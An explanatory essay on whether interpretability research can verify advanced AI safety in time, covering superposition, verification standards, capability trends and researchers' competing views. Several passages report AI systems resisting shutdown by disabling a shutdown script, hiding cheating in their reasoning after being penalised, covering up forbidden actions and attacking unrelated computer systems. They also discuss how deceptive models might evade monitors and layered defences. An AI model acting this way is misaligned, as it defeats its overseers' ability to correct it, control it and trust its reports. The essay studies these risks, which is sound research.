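# Whether deep learning can be understood in time to verify the safety of advanced AI before deployment

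## What it means to understand and to verify a neural network

A neural network is a program made up mostly of adjustable numbers called weights. Its simple units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, and it underlies almost all of today's advanced AI, including the language models behind chatbots. An automatic procedure sets the weights, not engineers, and nobody can yet explain in detail why a large network responds as it does. Researchers disagree about whether they will be able to explain this soon enough to show that a very capable system is safe before anyone uses it. They disagree partly because "understand", "verify" and "before deployment" can each mean several things.

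### How training sets the weights

Take a network whose job is to label photographs as car, dog or cat. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of its training. The architecture fixes which neurons connect to which. The data are photographs with correct labels. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The learning rule changes the weights to bring the loss down:

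θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and the rule moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the network gives a photograph of a car a 30% chance of being a car, one step raises that figure slightly. Training starts from random weights and repeats the step many times.

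Anyone with access to the computer can record every weight at every step of training, so Simon and colleagues argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque. But knowing that one weight is −0.037 doesn't tell anyone what it does. This is what people mean when they say that networks are "grown, not built", a phrase the blog Astral Codex Ten repeats. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares a plant with a bridge, whose engineer chose each beam to carry a load and can say which load. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the insides of models at the AI company Anthropic, uses the comparison of a mouse. His team switches off part of a model and watches what the model stops doing, which is how one would study an animal but a strange way to study a program.

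### Features, circuits and superposition

A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a given input, and a layer's activation is the list of numbers its neurons produce. That list defines a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a concept that the network represents internally, and researchers often take it to be a direction in that space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 whose activation rises when a car is in view. The weights leading into this neuron have a readable role: they make it respond to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. A connected group of features that carries out one step of a computation in this way is called a circuit.

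In the next layer, however, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and hypothesize that overlapping concepts in this way lets a network store more of them than it has neurons.

A layer of two neurons can show how that could work. It can represent three features as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: car is (1, 0), dog is (−0.5, 0.87) and cat is (−0.5, −0.87). To read off "car", the next layer multiplies the two activations by the corresponding numbers in the car arrow, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. A photograph of a car alone then gives 1 for car and 0 for the other two. A photograph of a car and a dog gives 0.5 for each of them, which is weaker but still correct. If all three appear, the arrows cancel and both activations are zero. The scheme is useful as long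 as the concepts seldom appear together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks of this form to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it kept more than two, with some interference between them. Layers in real networks can fit many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

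This makes individual neurons harder to interpret. In the two-neuron layer, the first neuron's activation changes for cars, dogs and cats. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. The best-known example, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

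Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. Its loss penalises both errors in reconstructing the original activations and total feature activity. For the toy layer, it would turn two numbers into three, one each for car, dog and cat, with most of them zero most of the time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into 4,096 features and judged most of them interpretable. One of the original neurons had responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

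These definitions are not quite settled. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the startup Goodfire, argued that the cat-and-car neuron had a single meaning all along. He thinks it detects V-shaped outlines, because fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. In a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, he now finds one main meaning in about 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*; in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard for "one meaning" is too loose, and doubts that partial readings of neurons can guarantee a complete picture. Explaining most of what a neuron does is a good scientific result, but it may not be enough for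 safety, because the unexplained part could be what makes the model unsafe.

### Physics, biology and psychology

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a neural network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would provide most of what is needed to verify safety. But the definition is broad enough to include fixing one fault by editing one circuit, which would verify very little.

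Simon and colleagues distinguish three levels at which people study networks, and they compare them to physics, biology and psychology.

The physics is the study of the training process. For the photograph network, a theory at this level might predict how quickly errors fall as the amount of data grows, without reference to wheels. Some regularities of this kind are already known. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points to scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's final loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can forecast a large model's loss before training it.

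The biology is the study of the mechanisms that training produces, such as the wheels-and-windows circuit. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding these parts and steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

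Psychology covers the behavior of the whole model, including its capabilities, personality and goals. Most safety claims are at this level, such as "The assistant will not deceive its users." A researcher could predict a model's loss to three decimal places without any idea whether that claim is true. Simon and colleagues accept that the level they study is the farthest from behavior, and they expect interpretability to connect the two.

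### What a safety claim has to name

People who say they have "checked" a network may have done any of four different things.

Testing a network means running inputs through it and judging the outputs. The results show how the network behaves on those inputs and, by extrapolation, on similar ones. Nguyen recalls a well-known study in which image classifiers recognised cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. Those classifiers would have scored well on a test set full of cows in meadows.

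In an audit, an investigator searches for flaws using whatever access they have. An auditor of the photograph network might trace the car circuit or inspect the training pictures. Finding a flaw is conclusive, but the weight of finding none depends on how thorough the search was.

An estimate quantifies how often a network makes errors. If a network makes no errors on 3,000 photographs drawn at random from its intended use, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand, provided that future photographs come from the same source.

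A formal proof is a derivation, checkable by computer, that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. For the photograph network, it might show that no change to the pixels below a certain size can switch the label from "car" to "dog". Nguyen notes that such methods are hard to scale to modern architectures and mostly suit cases where someone can state precisely what counts as correct. Nobody can define a car in terms of pixels, and Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning because of this sort of difficulty. Harmless advice is unlikely to be easier to specify than a car.

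Verification here means showing, with evidence that others can recheck, that a stated safety claim holds to a stated confidence. "The model is safe" can't be verified until someone specifies the system, the property, the conditions and the confidence. The system includes more than the network, because developers now give language models standing instructions and connect them to outside tools. A model with access to a company's payment software needs different verification from the same model when it can only write text. A complete claim, which an engineer could try to refute, might be that this version of the network, with this camera, in daylight on dry roads, misses a car within 50 metres in fewer than one frame in a million, with 95% confidence. A safety case is the structured argument that would bring together the evidence for such a claim.

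"Before deployment" can mean before public or before internal deployment. Public deployment begins when outsiders can use a model. Internal deployment begins earlier, when a laboratory starts using the model on its own code and research. A check that ends just before public release comes in time to protect customers, but too late for the weeks or months in which the model already had access to the developer's systems. The check must be finished before public deployment if the danger is misuse by outsiders, and before internal deployment if the danger is that the model might sabotage the research it assists with. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can then alter the model, so the system in use may no longer be the one that was verified.

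### Where the worry began

Classical learning theory offered an explanation of why a network that does well on its training images also does well on new ones. A limited family of models cannot fit arbitrary data, so a model from that family that fits its data has probably found a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether neural networks are limited in this way. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would score. The same network trained in the same way on the true labels scored 85.75%.

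Only the labels differed between the two runs. An explanation that refers only to the network and the training rule must therefore predict the same result for both, and so it explains neither. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, makes the failure exact:

R = E[ sup over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The σᵢ are coin flips, each +1 or −1, the xᵢ are the n training inputs, and h ranges over every function the network could compute. R is the average success of the best of these functions at matching random labels. For a network that can match any labels, R is about 1, its maximum, and a guarantee based on R allows any test error. Regularizers, such as a penalty on large weights, are meant to discourage memorising, but they do not explain most of the network's success either. Adding two of them raised the score on true labels only to 89.05%.

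Networks do generalize, and a test on fresh images from the same source is as valid as it was before this result. But Zhang and colleagues removed a reason, available in advance, to expect good behaviour where nobody has tested. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the matter as a puzzle ten years later.

Ali Rahimi of Google made this complaint in December 2017 while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering almost always comes before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He added that a preference for provable methods had once led the field to abandon neural networks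 for more than ten years, even though they worked.

LeCun's history is a fair reply to the insult. It shows that machines tend to come before the theories that explain them, but not how long those theories take to arrive. The delay is what matters if some failures would be too severe to learn from. Deep learning does not yet have such a theory, and even Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, describe the training and use of large models as more alchemy than science.

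There are four competing views of what to expect. The most pessimistic is that AI capabilities are growing faster than understanding can, so verification will come too late unless development slows. Others think mechanistic interpretability can become a reliable way to examine models in time, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in an essay. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of how training shapes a network, will provide the foundation that safety work now lacks. Some researchers would build AI systems that people can prove safe rather than wait for an explanation of today's networks.

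## The case that understanding will come too late

Pessimists make two claims. The first is that present methods cannot show with high reliability that a very capable system is safe, and that more work along the same lines will not change this in time. The second is that AI capabilities will keep advancing in the meantime. Their argument depends on both. If interpretability were on course to provide near-certainty, rapid advances in capability would only make the schedule tight. Slow research would do little harm if developers were willing to pause for ten years.

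Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has made a detailed case for the first step. He used to think that examining a model's internals was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive model can give testers whatever answers they want to see, but would have much more trouble faking the computation behind them. In May 2025 he explained why this no longer convinced him. He agrees that judging a model by its outputs has deep flaws, but he thinks people who point them out tend to assume, without argument, that interpretability has none as deep.

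He loosely defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He is referring to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person, and is more hopeful about the systems that will come before it.

### Six reasons for doubt

Interpretability tools miss some of what a model represents. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for undoing superposition, reconstruct activations only approximately. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, reports that larger sparse autoencoders pick up new concepts that had previously been part of the reconstruction error. So the smaller ones' error was not just noise, and nobody knows how many concepts the larger ones still miss.

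Researchers also have no independent way to know what a large model is computing, so they judge their explanations by proxy measures, which can improve without anyone learning much. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower error. Yet in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024. Nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what reducing it would let anyone do. When the team tried using the autoencoders' features for practical tasks, such as detecting a known concept, much simpler methods worked better.

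Nanda gave the podcast host Robert Wiblin an example of how a good result can easily mislead. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had found the stored fact and replaced it. But when later researchers told a model edited this way that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it answered Rome. The edit had probably left the old fact in place and overrode it with a stronger association. Both explanations fit the train directions, and only the question about Obama distinguished them. The difference would matter a great deal to someone trying to remove knowledge of bioweapons from a model.

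The next difficulty is what Nanda calls the long tail. Models seem to contain some clean structure, such as the step through Texas that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside many odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned habits. Interpretability research has explained some of the clean structure but little of the rest. Nanda guesses that an important capability like deception belongs to the clean part, but he can't be sure.

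This makes it very hard to prove that a model has no deceptive circuit, because an audit that finds none may have missed one. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new model is deceptive, and that an audit catches nine in ten deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of deception to about 1.1%. This is a large improvement, and Nanda thinks detection of this moderate quality would be very valuable, but the risk is still well above one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the catch rate is known. Measuring it would require a collection of deceptive models that resemble the one being audited, and people have studied the newest model least.

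Scale is a more ordinary problem, since most of the best results come from toy models or outdated language models. Nanda considers this tractable, but he expects language models to do much of the work, and their mistakes would then enter the explanation.

Lastly, a capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that researchers' tools cannot read it. For now this is the weakest of the six reasons. Nanda told Wiblin that he thinks this is possible but very difficult, and that there is no real evidence of models doing it. He said a prisoner planning an escape would find it harder to fool a good brain scan than a guard reading his notebook. Models also get little feedback on whether they have evaded a tool. But developers could accidentally provide that feedback if they penalised a model in training whenever a detector found signs of deception. OpenAI researchers tried the equivalent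 with written reasoning. When they penalised signs of cheating in a model's reasoning, it kept cheating at programming tests but stopped mentioning it.

Nanda thinks more generally that nobody should be very confident about any complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. One reader asked him about a deception detector from the safety organisation Apollo Research, which the reader said was 95–99% accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if such detectors exceeded 99% accuracy on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models.

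He limits his conclusion to what human researchers can achieve. He doesn't feel able to predict what would happen if AI systems did thousands of years' worth of interpretability research in a data centre, which he thinks is reasonably likely to happen before superintelligence. This exception is so large that the first step of the pessimists' argument is much stronger against human research than against research in general.

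### Running only the part that people understand

One reader suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part instead of having to show that the remaining 0.1% is harmless. If the stripped-down model is still good enough to do research, it can help explain the missing part, or supervise the full model while people work on that.

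Another reader accepted the logic but thought the premise was very far from being met. This reader estimated that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain.

A more troubling reply is that labelling a model's features may not amount to understanding them. For a photograph, a sparse autoencoder might output the feature "car" at a strength of 0.73. In a model rebuilt from these features, later layers receive that number and may treat 0.73 differently from 0.71 for reasons the label doesn't explain. The feature may also respond, on rare inputs, to something that isn't a car. The rebuilt model would then carry over behaviour that nobody has understood, even though the labels make it seem understood.

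Researchers could close some of this gap with a stricter test, in which they replace 0.73 with whatever their written explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. The critic who raised the problem allows that a stricter definition of understanding might rescue the proposal, but worries that a very large number of small rules, each sensible by itself, might combine into something nobody foresaw. The critic also worries that a superintelligence might deliberately hide something in the part that people believe they understand, and puts the chance of that above 0.1%, which alone would use up the whole margin of error.

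It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If it measures the share of weights, 0.1% of a model with a trillion weights would be a billion weights, enough for a complete language model about the size of the larger versions of GPT-2. If it measures performance, a circuit that matters in only one situation in a million would barely affect it. The proposal improves on searching for every possible deceptive circuit because it gives researchers something to build and test, but establishing its first premise would require solving most of the original problem.

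Someone else questioned whether safety requires anything so complete. On this view, a model that is both very capable and nearly aligned will either help its developers improve the next model or fake its cooperation and pass on its own goals. Researchers would then need to learn only whether deception is high and rising across generations or low and falling. Interpretability would have to accomplish much less, but researchers would still need a method that measures deception the same way in each new model. Without independent knowledge of how deceptive each model is, it's hard to know whether a lower measurement means less deception or a less accurate method.

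### How fast capability is growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of the pace. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done, and scores each task by how long a skilled person takes. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, though METR also publishes a stricter version at 80%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these horizons:

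| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2, the previous leader, came out only two months before Opus 4.6 and had half its horizon. But because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, the confidence interval for its horizon was wide, from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 5 hours, the apparent acceleration would disappear.

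METR has since added longer tasks and published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold per year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the previous update, had already noted the faster rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

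These figures come from tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and work inside AI companies is messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* collects what the companies have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, models manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. The contrast is less stark at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

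If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would close in about a year and a half. Naam replies that real work improves much more slowly, at least at 80% success, so the gap is widening. He may well be right, since a company needs reliable work, not just occasional successes. But the pessimists' case holds even if the benchmark is inaccurate, as long as dangerous capability arrives before reliable understanding does. A delay of two or three years helps only if someone can say how interpretability could reach something like 99.9% in that time, and Nanda's list gives little reason to think that human researchers could get it there.

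The METR update also found, perhaps more importantly, that models did worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Training works best where a computer can check the answer. Much capability research can be checked this way, for example by a test score, but an explanation of a model's internals has no answer key. If that difference lasts, the tools that speed up capability research will help less with understanding.

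Development at Anthropic, a leading AI company, has also sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at the company from August to October 2026 and concluded that it was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that forecast. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

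Wiblin suggested to Nanda that fast releases are a particular problem for interpretability. Researchers learn how to read last year's model, but the worrying model is always the new one, which may have a different architecture and behave differently. By the time they have adapted their tools, the company may have released the next one. Nanda replied that interpretability is itself a kind of AI research, so AI could speed it up too. He also thinks it needs unusually little computing power. He didn't deny that it would be dangerous to be catching up when AI systems are improving themselves.

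In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that the opportunity to understand AI is shrinking. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they think that progress can itself make models harder to understand. When AI systems design and refine other AI systems, people see the results but lose track of how they came about. AI agents that communicate mainly with each other may also drift away from language that people can follow. Horvitz and West fear, too, that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI.

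This is a warning, and they do not measure how fast understanding is shrinking. They also do not conclude that the effort is hopeless. They think partial understanding can catch some risks early, and they want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that people can examine. Researchers would also need to check a system's explanation of its own design, which again raises the question of what they could check it against.

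### Layered defences or no superintelligence

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Nanda's team has given up on reverse-engineering whole models. It now starts with a safety problem, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test, and looks for a version it can study in current models. It tries the easiest method first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks whether this amounts to giving up and answers "Maybe?", then argues that near-complete understanding was never necessary for AI to go well.

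A study of shutdown illustrates the team's point. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer and had been told that the machine would soon shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the maths, although it had seemed to be protecting itself. When they changed the instructions so that shutdown took priority, it complied every time. They did not need to examine the model's internals. Outside researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer instructions, so the explanation may not carry over to other models.

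Some researchers think this approach gives up too much. One critic argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by their expected usefulness, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. Unlike Newton, however, the team has a deadline, and it wants results within about ten years, preferably sooner.

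Each method is unreliable under the pragmatic approach, so Nanda wants to use several at once. He compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. A detector that needs little compute might monitor a model's activations constantly, and a second model might read the written reasoning whenever the detector flags a possible problem. Other checks could compare answers from several copies of the model that cannot coordinate with each other.

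The arithmetic looks excellent at first. If each of three layers misses one threat in ten, and they miss independently, all three together miss one in a thousand, which is exactly Nanda's standard. Everything depends on the independence. For two layers that each miss a share p of threats, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p at 10%, independent layers both miss 1% of threats. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. If the failures coincide completely, the second layer adds nothing.

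Nanda accepts the condition and says that interpretability adds value as long as its errors differ from those of other methods. The errors probably do differ when the faults are ordinary, because a bug in a detector is unrelated to a careless reader's mistakes. It's harder to be confident of this when a capable system is trying to get past the defences. A model that recognises a test can behave well on every check that relies on it. Readable reasoning could also disappear for all the layers that use it if developers switch to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

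Another reader suggested that enough safeguards might let people hold off a superintelligence, since he could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, if it started without its queen. Nanda answered that Stockfish had learned ordinary chess, whereas a superintelligence would have learned about a world that contains these safeguards. A chess program trained to play without its queen does exist. Its reported rating is 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limits, so it beats most people who play it. People would still win with a large enough advantage, but nobody knows how large an advantage the safeguards provide.

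In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also start from the opacity of neural networks but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that nobody can read from a network's weights what it will pursue outside training, because many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. A superhuman system with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct it, so its developers would have to succeed at the first attempt with a system they don't understand. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build such systems with anything like present methods, and call for an international agreement to prevent it.

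Somewhat better interpretability tools would not change the pessimists' minds. Yudkowsky has argued that catching an opaque AI system plotting does not show anyone how to build one that won't, and that training away the visible signs of plotting partly teaches the system to hide it. The OpenAI experiment with written reasoning is a small example of training that teaches concealment.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Nanda sees only three options: not to create superintelligence, to have weaker AI systems find better methods first, or to deploy it without fully reliable safeguards and hope for the best. Yudkowsky and Soares insist on the first. Nanda's work is mostly a bet on the second, since layered defences could control early systems while they are useful but not yet able to overwhelm those defences. That period would have to last long enough for the research to get done.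 If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from a month to a year in about thirteen months.

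## The case that interpretability can mature in time

Optimists and pessimists about interpretability agree that AI is far ahead of anyone's understanding of it, but the optimists think research can close the gap. The best-known version of their case is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Amodei, who as Anthropic's chief executive also has some control over how fast the gap grows.

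Amodei begins with the opacity of models. Developers can't see the computation behind a model's answers, so they can't rule out that it will deceive them. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only by trying them. Banks can't use a model for mortgage decisions where the law demands an explanation. Opacity also makes it harder to find evidence about the danger itself. In April 2025 Amodei knew of no solid evidence of models seeking power except in rather artificial experiments, so people had to judge the risk on theory. He sympathised both with those who found the theory convincing and with those who found it laughable.

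Transparency wouldn't solve all of these problems. A developer who knew exactly where a model stores its knowledge of viruses would still have to decide how much of it to share with a medical researcher. But opacity is the main difficulty with deception.

### A brain scan for models

Amodei next argues that recent methods work. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers had also begun to trace circuits, and some teams had used interpretability tools to help find a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model.

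He acknowledged that much work remained. Even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. Researchers had found only a few circuits by hand, but he expected a model to contain millions.

The long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find many kinds of problem, such as a tendency to lie or a weakness to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix any problems, and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. Amodei says they should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan results, because it could learn to pass the scan without losing the problem. He also says they should avoid using the scan too often to guide changes to the same model, because each use passes the model a little information about what the scan detects.

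There is another reason for the second condition. Suppose a scan misses one deceptive model in ten, and a developer retrains and rescans any model that fails. If retraining never removes the deception and each scan is independent, a deceptive model has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten scans.

### Spending a lead

Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it arrived by then, the scan would come at least three years too late.

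He believes that people can't stop AI progress but can influence the order in which things arrive. He wanted more researchers to work on interpretability and governments to make companies disclose how they test models. He also proposed export controls on advanced chips, to give interpretability more time. Neither side would dare to wait if the two were level, but if China couldn't get enough of these chips, the United States and its allies might have a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to hold back the most powerful systems while interpretability caught up, and still finish first.

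Even a two-year wait from 2027 ends in 2029, a year before Amodei's most hopeful date for the scan. So the plan works only if powerful AI comes somewhat later than he feared, or if a partly working scan is good enough. He thinks every improvement helps. But in a footnote he doubted that even companies within democratic countries would slow down, with so much money at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just persuade them, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The research would therefore have to partly succeed before anyone gave it the time it needs.

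The American lead over China is now at the short end of what Amodei hoped for, or below it. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at 6 or 7 months, but estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. That difference helps Amodei's plan, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so a six-month pause wouldn't necessarily shorten the lead by six months.

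Amodei has become more willing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. It also alarmed him that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense to him, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete halt, and lists the ability to look inside a model among the factors that determine whether people keep control of it.

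Anthropic has postponed training its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, and may extend the delay. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter lead that Amodei once hoped to use, and the company is devoting the delay to security and alignment in general, not just interpretability.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In the 2025 essay, Amodei also set a nearer target for Anthropic, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He didn't define "reliably" or "most", so it will be hard to say for certain whether the company has met this target.

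Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of detail. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

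One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that Claude and other models have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Someone has to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was computing when it acted.

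None of this contradicts the 2027 goal, since a team could learn to detect most problems without understanding everything else in a model, and that may even be faster. But Lindsey says researchers urgently need to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitoring, and much of his team's recent work has explained incidents that a reliable scan would have flagged before they happened. If "by 2027" means the start of that year, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal, and even the end of the year looks ambitious.

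### Reading neurons directly

On 15 October 2026, while Anthropic's team was turning away from full reverse-engineering, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that full reverse-engineering may be fairly easy. Cammarata, who had helped make it seem so hard, calls this a working hypothesis. He thinks researchers went wrong when they decided that neurons were too tangled to study and trained sparse autoencoders to produce a tidier substitute.

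By then the substitute had disappointed many of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that teams who mapped the same model got different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion.

Cammarata had seen the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds looking for a common feature and settled on the V shape. It's easy to invent a common theme after the fact, so the neuron's response to other images is better evidence. Nobody would have predicted that response from "cats and cars". The neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times. IBTimes UK adds that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

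Cammarata also withdraws the claim about the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. InceptionV1 had seemed to store its car feature in dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. He now says that no later layer does. He never saw a second example and knows of none that has been published.

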